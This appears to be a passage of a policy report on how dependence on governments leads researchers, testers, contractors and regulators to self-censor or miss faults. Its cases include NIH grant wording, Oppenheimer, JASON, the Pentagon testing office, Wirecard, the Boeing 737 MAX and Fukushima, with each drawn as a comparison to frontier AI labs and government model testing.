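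These researchers depended on the funder more than a frontier lab usually depends on a government, because they could not have done the study without the funder's money or data. A lab owns its models and pays for most of its own tests. The two situations are most alike when government testers work on a lab's model under a nondisclosure agreement, since the lab may then need the testers' permission to publish their findings.

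### Self-censorship by US researchers since 2025

Researchers sometimes censor themselves before a funder has punished anyone. In 2003 members of Congress questioned grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had made for research on sexuality and HIV. Kempner (2008) studied how the researchers responded in *The Chilling Effect*. According to *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the NIH rescinded no grants, but researchers removed words that their critics might search for.

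The pressure was much stronger in 2025. After executive orders by President Trump, federal agencies began to screen grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", and newspapers published lists of the words. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examined how economists responded. Economists often post working papers before journals review them, so changes in their writing show up quickly. The researchers searched the summaries of 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for flagged words. They used a language model to pick out the papers that used these words in connection with gender, race or the environment, because in economics "equity" often means shares.

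They then compared universities that got an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with other US universities. From 2025, the proportion of papers using flagged words in these contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. This fall is fairly large, since only about 11 per cent of papers in the sample used the words this way. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although a simpler before-and-after comparison gives a fall of 2.7 points, which is statistically significant.

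Lost grants cannot easily explain the fall. Only 18 per cent of the US papers acknowledged federal money, and excluding them left the estimate about the same. The government also has no direct control over working papers. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment. This suggests that some economists changed their subjects as well as their vocabulary, though neither half of the fall is statistically significant by itself. The share of a university's research money that came from the government predicted the fall, but the dollar amount did not.

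Other results are weaker. When the researchers followed individual economists and classified them by their own university instead of their co-authors', the fall was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. Rohner and colleagues reported a fall of 7.5 points in the first version of the study, from February 2026. That version used about half as many papers and classified universities by their dependence on the National Science Foundation alone. The estimate may change again. It also measures only the difference between two groups of universities, so it would miss any self-censorship that was equally common in both.

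NIH officials asked for some of the changes. Under guidance from March 2025, staff were to have "the DEI language removed" from awards that mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion but did not support such activities. Xie and colleagues followed 5,461 continuing projects whose summaries had contained such terms. By the next year's award, 39.7 per cent of the summaries contained none of them, compared with less than 0.1 per cent a year earlier. An edit demanded by an official is censorship by the funder rather than self-censorship, but the public record does not show who made each change.

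Software uses the same summaries to calculate how much the NIH spends on minority health. Among continuing projects counted in that category, 99.4 per cent stayed in it if their summaries were unchanged. Only 15.7 per cent stayed if their summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although the projects were still receiving money. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose summaries had dropped such a name. The stated aims or methods had also changed in 49 of them, but the reviewers could not tell from the new text whether the research itself had changed. A count of the dangers listed in labs' system cards would have the same weakness. It might fall because a lab was afraid, because an official had asked for an edit, or because the models had become safer.

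Researchers had good reason to worry about losing their grants. A list of terminated grants at some point included 46.7 per cent of the NIH awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8 per cent of all NIH awards, though the agency may since have restored most of them. In a survey by SciOPS, a project at Arizona State University, 55 per cent of academic scientists said they had edited keywords in research proposals. Almost half had reframed research topics, 43 per cent had warned students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public, and more than a third had abandoned some research plans, according to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. Most had not reduced their efforts to get federal money. The abandoned plans are a more serious sign than the edited keywords, since editing a keyword may only be a way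 of filling in a form as the funder wants.

Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports on a survey from autumn 2025 that received 4,003 responses. Twenty per cent of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics because of state laws, rising to 29 per cent in states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender. But fewer than 3 per cent of the people contacted replied, and those with a complaint were probably more likely to do so. The question was also about state laws, so the answers are weak evidence about the effect of federal grants.

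If vulnerability to political pressure depends on the government's share of a budget, frontier labs should be less vulnerable than universities, unless officials can also block the labs' private sales. But labs are more exposed in another way. When one economist drops a subject, thousands of others can still take it up, whereas only a lab and the few testers it admits can examine a model before release. Like scientists who abandon a project, a lab that decides not to test for a politically awkward danger would have no finding to suppress, and its employees would have none to leak.

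### Contractors that became more transparent

Companies that sell to the US government seem to tell investors more. *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency* (Samuels, 2020) compared new federal contractors with similar companies that had not won contracts, and found that the new contractors' financial reporting improved. The data covered more than $7 trillion of contracts from 2000 to 2016. In a 2018 draft, Samuels measured transparency by whether managers published forecasts, how soon after year-end a company announced its earnings, and how often its share price failed to move, which can be a sign that investors have little information.

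Samuels argues that government suppliers have better information to give investors because the government checks their accounts in great detail, which forces them to keep better records. Before awarding a contract, officials examine whether a company can track its costs and its employees' hours. If a later audit finds problems, they can withhold payment.

Reporting improved more after a contract when the government checked more, for example when it repaid a supplier's costs instead of paying a fixed price. This suggests that managers' liking for announcing good news was not the only reason for the improvement. Samuels also studied a 1970 law that imposed common accounting standards on defence contractors, over the industry's objections. The contractors' shares then traded more actively than those of other companies in the same industries. A first contract cannot explain this, because the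 contractors had been selling to the military for years. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), which covers 4 million contracts, also finds that government suppliers report more accurately, partly because their internal controls improve after they start selling to the government.

These results are compatible with the evidence from newspapers and universities because the two concern different kinds of information. A purchasing officer wants to know whether a supplier's costs are real, and an accurate earnings forecast doesn't embarrass anyone in government. But a minister may resent a front-page story about bribery or a study of failing hospitals. Both pressures could affect the same lab. It might start recording its models' failures more carefully to satisfy a government customer, while its chief executive stops criticising export policy to avoid annoying a minister.

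Of the subjects in these studies, the contractors Samuels examined are the most like frontier labs in form, because they are companies that compete for government work and know things about their products that the buyer does not. But the audits were about money, and for the findings to apply to labs, a defence agency would have to ask about a model's faults as persistently as it asks about costs. In its January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon told officials to worry more about delay than about "imperfect alignment". Investors also expect to see financial information, whereas a lab might report a model's faults only to the agency.

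## Case histories from defence research and weapons testing

A defence ministry may want accurate accounts from its suppliers but be less pleased to hear that a weapon doesn't work or that a policy is mistaken. Since the Second World War, the US government has relied on outside scientists and its own testers to report such problems, and most of these experts have relied on the government for money, secret information or both. In several well-documented cases, officials disliked what the experts did or said, and what happened to the experts depended largely on who else needed them and which rules protected them.

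### Oppenheimer's security clearance

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He later advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built nuclear weapons for the military, and he needed a security clearance to read the secret material he advised on. In October 1949 an AEC committee he chaired recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman rejected that advice three months later.

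The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. The charges cited his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June 1954 the commissioners confirmed that result by four votes to one, with Henry Smyth dissenting (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

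It is hard to say whether Oppenheimer would have kept his clearance if he had supported the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) cleared him in 1947, when it already knew about most of his associations, and the quarrel over the bomb came afterwards, which is consistent with retaliation. But President Eisenhower tightened the security rules for government employees in 1953, and Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers during the war. The commissioners' majority opinion relied on his character and associations rather than his views on the bomb. No court examined whether retaliation or security concerns explained the decision. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided it because the AEC's process was flawed and broke its own rules.

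Neither fame nor the support of many fellow scientists saved Oppenheimer's security clearance, because the agency that accused him also judged him. He still ran a research institute in Princeton and could speak freely about nuclear policy, but he had lost access to the secret information that made his advice valuable. Officials could do something similar to a frontier lab by withdrawing its employees' clearances. The lab could still criticise the military's use of its models, but it would know much less about that use.

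### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Oppenheimer's work was secret from the start, but in the 1970s university researchers began to publish new encryption methods that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, might have been unable to break. Most of these researchers did not need NSA money because they had university jobs and could apply to the civilian National Science Foundation for grants.

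The government had some legal powers over university researchers' work. In 1978 the patent office sent George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, a letter invoking a 1951 law on secret inventions. He risked punishment if he revealed how his invention worked to anyone except federal agents, according to an appendix to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). His university protested, the press reported the case, and the government lifted the secrecy order within months.

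Officials could also use export rules against a talk given inside the United States. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that these rules cover technical data as well as goods. Officials had applied them to research presented at open scientific meetings, since a foreigner in the audience might take the information home. The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in June 2026, when it treated foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models as an export.

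In 1980 the dispute spread to research funding. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the NSA's attempt to fund mathematical proposals that researchers had sent to the National Science Foundation. The attempt became front-page news that August. Government contracts and grants sometimes included clauses requiring review before publication, so a researcher who changed funders might also have to accept new limits on what to publish.

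A congressional subcommittee was already investigating, and in December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) published its report, with nearly 60 pages on public cryptography. Two months later, a group of academics and officials convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary.

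The researchers got fairly good terms because the NSA controlled little that they needed and could not be sure that courts would let it censor privately funded mathematics. Researchers kept publishing, and cryptography became a large academic field. But nobody knows how many authors removed a paragraph at the agency's request or avoided a subject because they expected such a request.

The US government's 2026 scheme for early access to AI models is voluntary, as the review of cryptography research was, but AI labs are in a weaker position to refuse. A cryptographer who refused review could usually still publish and keep a university salary, whereas a lab that refuses early access risks export controls on its model.

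### JASON and its sponsors

JASON, a group of academic scientists, has studied technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960. It chooses its own members but needs a government sponsor. Other agencies order studies through the sponsor's contract, so JASON can lose several customers if the sponsor ends that contract.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, first lost its sponsor in 2002, after it refused to admit members chosen by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that funded it. A more senior Pentagon research office took over the contract later that year. The dispute was about membership rather than any particular finding, but a sponsor that chooses its advisers may be able to avoid unwelcome findings by picking people who are unlikely to reach them.

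In 2019 the Pentagon ended the arrangement again. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) describes a House hearing that April at which Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew about the termination. She ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and was trying to commission two JASON reports. She answered that she knew "something was going on".

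On 25 April Gordon-Hagerty offered JASON a temporary contract while the group looked for a new sponsor. According to Physics World, the NNSA was considering JASON studies on three questions about the nuclear stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that members of both parties in the House and Senate wrote to the acting defense secretary the following week in support of JASON. In December Congress directed the Pentagon to reach an arrangement with the group, according to a blog post by Lobner.

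The Pentagon's reasons for dropping JASON are less clear. Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, speculated to Physics World that the group's disagreements with government policy had played a part. He also saw a wider trend against independent advice, since the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. The Federation also raised the possibility that the office in charge may simply have lost interest, in which case it saw little point in forcing that office to remain the sponsor when other agencies wanted the work.

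JASON survived because it had several customers within the same government, and one of them needed its help badly enough to act within weeks. An expert body with only one customer does not have this protection. Similar protection may explain why the NSA reportedly kept its contract with Anthropic while Hegseth was trying to exclude the company.

JASON has survived, but the public cannot always read its work. The Department of Agriculture commissioned a JASON report on estimating crop production in 2016. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the report was unclassified, but the department refused to release it, and its lawyers argued that the law protects advice given while officials are making a decision. Scientists' frank advice to an agency may therefore reach no one else.

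### The annual letters on nuclear weapons

The directors of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, can't change sponsors as JASON did. The government owns the laboratories, contractors run them, and the NNSA is their main customer. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so the president has to rely on the directors to judge whether the weapons would still work. A president who supports a test ban would not want to hear that a test is necessary, and one who wants to resume testing might not want to hear that it isn't.

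Congress therefore set rules for how the directors' judgments reach the president. It wrote their annual assessments into law in December 2002, according to legislative notes on CustomsMobile. Each director sends a report to the responsible cabinet secretary. The defense and energy secretaries must give the president every report "without change" by 1 February, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The secretaries may add comments and conclusions, but only in separate documents. Justia's *2018 US Code* requires the president to forward the material to Congress by 15 March.

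The directors must also report anything that harms their ability to make the assessment, so a director who lacks data or equipment can't simply write that no problem came to light. This matters because an agency can avoid bad news without editing a report, by ending funding for the work that might uncover a problem.

The directors have to write every year whether or not they have bad news, so a warning needs no special occasion. In most organisations, an expert who wants to warn the president has to decide to start a quarrel. A director who wanted to hide a serious problem would have to sign a misleading report that goes to both the president and Congress. In terms of the publication inequality, the annual duty lowers the chance of retaliation, because officials can't treat reporting as disloyal. It also makes silence riskier, because somebody may later discover that the signed report was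 wrong.

It is hard to judge how well this has worked, because the detailed reports are secret. No director is well known for having used the letter to contradict a president, which could mean that the weapons were sound, that the directors raised problems privately or that they held back. The law stops a secretary from changing a finished report, but the secretary could still phone the director beforehand to influence it. The laboratories may also be biased, since they earn money from maintaining the weapons they assess.

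### The Pentagon's operational testing office

Congress gave the Pentagon's weapons testers some of the same protection. In 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Soldiers' M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam, and tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had gone badly. The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

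MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes that the president nominates the office's director and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. An annual public report lets taxpayers see which weapons have failed their tests, including some that the military services and their suppliers want the government to keep buying.

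In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), issued on 27 May, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also gave officials a week to end its contractor support and replaced its leadership. He promised to save more than $300 million a year by removing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

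That wording exposes a weakness in the 1983 law. Hegseth said the office would keep performing its legal duties, but with a fraction of the staff. Abolishing it or ordering it to stop reporting would have required Congress to change the law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled.

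The GAO studied the effects of the staff cuts in the first half of 2026. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the testing office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024 and between 237 and 266 in each of the three years before that. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing or when the Pentagon cancelled or merged them.

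Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, including some outside their expertise. They also lost access to central test data for about two months because officials had stopped work on the contract that supplied it. Staff feared that weapons could reach soldiers with unrecorded faults. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that this is a risk, not a confirmed case.

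The office regained some of its staff and had 45 civilian posts by January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment team went from ten posts to five and back to nine, while the land warfare team fell from nineteen to four and recovered only to five. A change of priorities could explain the difference, but a staffing total can hide how little capacity is left to find faults in one kind of weapon.

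There is no good evidence that Hegseth cut the office to punish it for a particular finding. He stated his policy reason in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, saying the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He wanted soldiers to have new weapons sooner, even if more of them had problems. Former defence officials agreed that the cuts might speed up deliveries but warned about the loss of independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The cuts therefore don't clearly meet the counterfactual condition for patronage, though they did reduce the number of people who could produce unwelcome findings.

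On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending. The Pentagon called this a security measure. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. Adversaries could already have copied the reports, which had been public for years, though AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts. POGO found that on 17 August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the same website, and it published its own copies. By the end of August, readers needed a Pentagon identity card to open the collection, according to Defense News.

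Congress has allies inside the executive branch but has had trouble enforcing its wishes. Under its 2026 defence act, the defence secretary must request enough money for the Pentagon's testing office to do its job. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of a spending law, but Military Times reported that the office had not submitted it by May 2026. The law also requires an unclassified annual report, yet in August Warren and Norcross were still asking when past reports would be made public again.

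The stockpile letters are easier to protect than the testing office. Three laboratories with thousands of employees do the technical work behind the letters, and the government can't cut that work sharply without endangering the weapons. The testing office could lose most of its staff without soldiers or voters noticing any immediate effect. A government that wanted fewer findings about AI models could similarly reduce CAISI's staff while leaving its formal duties in place.

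### Amazon and the JEDI contract

The strongest allegation of patronage in these cases came from Amazon. In October 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon had been the favourite. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, owned The Washington Post, whose coverage had often angered President Trump. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had made "repeated public and behind-the-scenes attacks" to deny it the contract and hurt Bezos, as SiliconANGLE (2020) reported.

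The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed the award in its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020), using interviews with more than 80 officials and over 33 gigabytes of documents. The officials who had scored the bids and chosen Microsoft said nobody had pressured them. Most of the career officials who made key decisions were unknown to the White House, and they testified that Trump's public remarks had not influenced the result, according to Courthouse News. Jim Mattis, a former defense secretary, did not recall discussing the contract, Amazon or Bezos with Trump.

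Pentagon lawyers told several witnesses not to answer investigators' questions about the most important conversations, those with the White House, because the president might claim a legal privilege over them (Breaking Defense, 2020). The inspector general's staff had sent written questions in advance so that the White House could identify the ones it objected to, and had repeatedly asked for a reply. They wrote that they could not definitively determine "the full extent or nature" of the contacts.

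The inspector general had fairly good evidence about the people who scored the bids and almost none about the people above them. An official can affect an award without speaking to the evaluators, for example by changing what the department asks for or when it decides. The evaluators might also have been influenced without realising it, or been unwilling to admit it. But presidents often keep their conversations confidential for reasons unrelated to guilt, so the refusal to answer does not support Amazon's claim either.

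In February 2020 a federal judge paused Microsoft's JEDI contract with the Pentagon, finding that Amazon was likely to prove that the Pentagon had made a mistake in evaluating part of Microsoft's bid. This was an ordinary procurement error, and the judge did not rule on whether Trump had interfered. The Pentagon reevaluated the bids and chose Microsoft again in September. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's allegation of political interference, which might have allowed the company to question officials under oath. But that July the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying that its needs had changed, and the case ended before the court tested the allegation.

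Amazon's allegation depended on private conversations, which the officials involved could keep secret, whereas in Anthropic's case officials gave many of their reasons in public posts, emails and a memo that a judge could read. Amazon still did fairly well. Its lawsuit helped delay the contract for well over a year, and in 2022 the company shared the replacement contracts with Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A smaller company might not have been able to pay for such a long case or wait so long for the work.

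### What famous cases leave out

Historians can study these cases because somebody powerful wanted a record of them. The AEC published the transcript of Oppenheimer's hearing, and Amazon could afford lawyers. Members of Congress investigated the cryptography dispute, defended JASON and asked the GAO to examine the testing cuts. The Navy's research advisory committee closed at about the same time as JASON nearly did, but it usually appears only as an aside in accounts of JASON.

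Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence ministry and its experts have 100 disagreements in a decade. In 70 of them, the experts soften their advice before anyone complains. In another 25, they persuade officials in private. In the remaining five, they go public, and the ministry punishes them in three. A historian who relies on newspapers and court files would find only the five public conflicts and might conclude that the ministry punishes 60 per cent of disagreements, when it actually punishes 3 per cent. The historian would also miss the 70 cases of softened advice, which are probably the greater loss to the public.

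These few cases can't be used to estimate how often governments punish experts, because they are the ones that drew attention. Project Maven is famous because Google's employees protested, while companies that quietly accepted similar work attracted much less attention. The cases also over-represent experts who were unusually eminent or had strong allies. Less prominent experts may have given way sooner or lost their positions without anyone writing about it.

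Drafts would be better evidence of quiet accommodation than published reports. If the first draft of a laboratory director's letter warned about a weapon and the final version did not, a historian could ask who had read the draft in between. Most such drafts are classified or no longer exist, and an expert who expects trouble may leave the warning out of the first draft too.

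## Case histories of national champions and their regulators

A government has its own reason to dislike bad news about a national champion. Official inquiries in Germany, the United States and Japan have examined regulators that missed or tolerated serious faults at such companies. In China, the payments and lending company Ant Group lost the government's favour days after its founder criticised financial regulators. No public inquiry has examined the Chinese government's treatment of Ant or France's defence of the AI lab Mistral in European negotiations, so officials' motives in those two cases are harder to establish.

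### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company, processed card payments for online merchants. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, few of which were technology firms. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts probably did not exist. Three days later it filed for insolvency.

The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, lists this and later warnings. In September 2016 a whistleblower took allegations to the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), the private body that checked German companies' accounts. Three months later FREP finished examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts and found no sign of errors. In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal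 documents attributing billions of euros in payments to 34 clients of a partner company. Eight of the clients had already stopped trading, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, directed much of its effort at Wirecard's critics. Some were short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, so they can profit from bad news even if it is false. BaFin began investigating such investors for market manipulation in March 2016. In early 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's law firm had found evidence of forgery in Singapore. On 18 February BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months, and on 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists. Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after the company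 had collapsed.

The most detailed account of the ban comes from a dissenting opinion to a later parliamentary inquiry, which heard more than 100 witnesses. The *Sondervotum* (2021), by the opposition parties FDP, Linke and Grüne, says that Munich prosecutors gave BaFin an unchecked story from Wirecard. The story was that Financial Times staff had tried to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join in the negative coverage, and that Bloomberg was demanding €6 million from Wirecard to refuse. Its sources were a convicted money launderer and Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard board member who later fled the country. According to the *Sondervotum*, staff at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wrote an opinion against the ban in only a few hours on a Friday afternoon, but two senior Bundesbank officials held it back after communicating with BaFin's head of securities supervision.

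BaFin's bank supervisors had also been selective about which information they shared. In 2016 a Bundesbank official summarised the Financial Times articles about Wirecard in a memo. A BaFin supervisor testified that he did not forward it to the securities department because he assumed his colleagues already knew about the allegations. But when Wirecard's finance chief phoned to complain about the falling share price and blame hedge funds, the supervisor passed his complaint on.

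According to the FDP, Linke and Grüne, investors took the ban as a sign that Wirecard was sound, and the company used it to raise new money. Dan McCrum, the journalist who wrote most of the early articles, told the inquiry that many investors had assumed regulators would have acted if anything were seriously wrong. A regulator that protects a company can therefore make true warnings about it less believable as well as riskier to publish.

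The three parties attribute the failure partly to a desire for a digital national champion and partly to prejudice against British and American critics. They add that Wirecard had hired former conservative politicians as lobbyists. Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted the company on a visit to China in 2019. She told the inquiry that promoting it had been right because the aim was access to the Chinese market, and that she learned of the allegations only in June 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Merkel unaware of Wirecard allegations when lobbying China* (2021).

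These parties had a political interest in blaming the government, since Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, was a candidate for chancellor that September. DW's *Wirecard* quotes their conclusion that he "bears political responsibility" for BaFin's failure. BaFin also had some reason to suspect Wirecard's critics, since two of the early ones had secretly bet against the company's shares in 2008. Three days before the ban, BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to protect the company. American regulators ignored detailed warnings about the fraudster Bernard Madoff for years, although he was not a national champion. National pride probably made BaFin readier to believe Wirecard, but bad judgement and weak powers might have produced the same result without it.

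ESMA looked for direct interference by the finance ministry and found none. BaFin had sent the ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, some before BaFin took action, so the ministry could have objected to a planned step. BaFin's executive board members also needed the ministry's agreement to renew their eight-year contracts. ESMA's reviewers did not receive a full list of phone calls and could read some reports only on a shared screen. ESMA also wasn't entirely disinterested, since it had issued a positive opinion on the short-selling ban in 2019. Its review covered financial reporting rather than short selling.

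FREP, unlike BaFin, fully met ESMA's standard for independence from government but still missed the fraud. It gave too little attention to foreign press reports and was not sceptical enough of the company's answers. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but FREP gave BaFin too little information to form any.

Wirecard accidentally helped to expose itself when it hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. KPMG could not get bank statements for the trust accounts. In June 2020 the company's regular auditor, EY, reported that the banks had said the confirmations of the €1.9 billion were forged. The inquiry's 4,500-page report heavily criticised EY for repeatedly approving the accounts, according to The Independent.

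Germany reformed its system fairly quickly. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42* (2021) records an admission at the inquiry that the country's laws, rules and institutions had been unable to prevent such a case. BaFin's president and its head of securities supervision left, and a 2021 law gave BaFin sole responsibility for checking company accounts. In July 2024 ESMA found that BaFin now fully complied with its guidelines and had agreed principles of cooperation with the government, according to Insight EU Monitoring (2024). Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* reports that ESMA still wanted BaFin to have more independence from Berlin and stricter disclosure of staff share trading. No scandal at another company that the government admires has yet tested the new rules.

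The criminal case has taken much longer. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, claimed that he was himself a victim, but judges dismissed this as baseless in September 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026)). A verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Boeing is one of the largest American exporters and a major defence contractor. In 2011 it began developing the 737 MAX because Airbus, its European competitor, was winning orders with a more efficient version of its short-haul aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

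In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Pilots knew little or nothing about MCAS before the first crash because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

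The FAA lets manufacturers' employees check much of the work on its behalf. It has too few engineers to do everything itself, and the people who designed a system usually understand it best. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more staff. But these employees get their salaries and promotions from the company they are checking. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

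The main account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee blamed a "culture of concealment" and conflicts of interest among the delegated employees, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Some people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, but the company dismissed the concerns or handled them inadequately, according to AirInsight's summary of the findings (2020). FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

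In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It may have expected the repair to arrive in time, but the Ethiopian crash came three months later. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators soon followed. Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump to argue that the aircraft was safe, but the United States grounded it on 13 March 2019.

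WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the House report. A committee appointed by Trump's transportation secretary had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020, finding the delegation system generally effective and warning against dismantling it. The two groups disagreed about the system more than about the facts of the crashes. Neither showed that officials had ordered the FAA to protect Boeing for the sake of exports. The FAA depended on Boeing for labour and knowledge, so the company could control what the agency learned even without political instruction.

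In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who do certification work on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The law also required an outside panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 that panel reported that some employees still hesitated to raise concerns because they feared retaliation. A month earlier, a door plug had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Federal investigators blamed Boeing and found that FAA oversight had been ineffective. In September 2025 the FAA again began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates itself, a power the agency had taken away for the MAX in 2019.

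Frontier labs have even more control over what governments know about their products, and CAISI has far fewer people than the FAA. If an agency comes to rely on a lab's staff to explain the results, it may miss what they leave out.

### Tokyo Electric Power

Japan imports nearly all its fuel, and in 2010 its government planned to get about half the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was in charge of that expansion. METI also housed NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, so inspectors who closed a reactor were obstructing their own employer's policy. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the largest utility, owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

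Government seismologists warned in 2002 that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along a stretch of coast that included the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that forecast to calculate a possible wave of 15.7 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and TEPCO did not give the figure to the regulator, NISA, until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

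The Diet, Japan's parliament, created the first independent commission in its history to investigate the Fukushima disaster (NAIIC, 2012). Its ten members included scientists, lawyers and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes its finding that regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions. The commission blamed the way the system was organised more than the competence of any individual, according to beSpacific's *Report*.

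In the 1990s, regulators were considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, which later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. They asked the utilities to draft the explanation of why such preparation was unnecessary. The commission also wrote that TEPCO worked very closely with the regulatory agencies and had "a large influence" on them, in a passage that Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) quotes. This fits even Carpenter and Moss's narrow definition of capture.

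People who reported problems had little protection. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an American engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors, told the Japanese authorities that the company had concealed damage at Fukushima. They gave TEPCO his name. The authorities took two years to make the falsified records public, and TEPCO's president and chairman then resigned.

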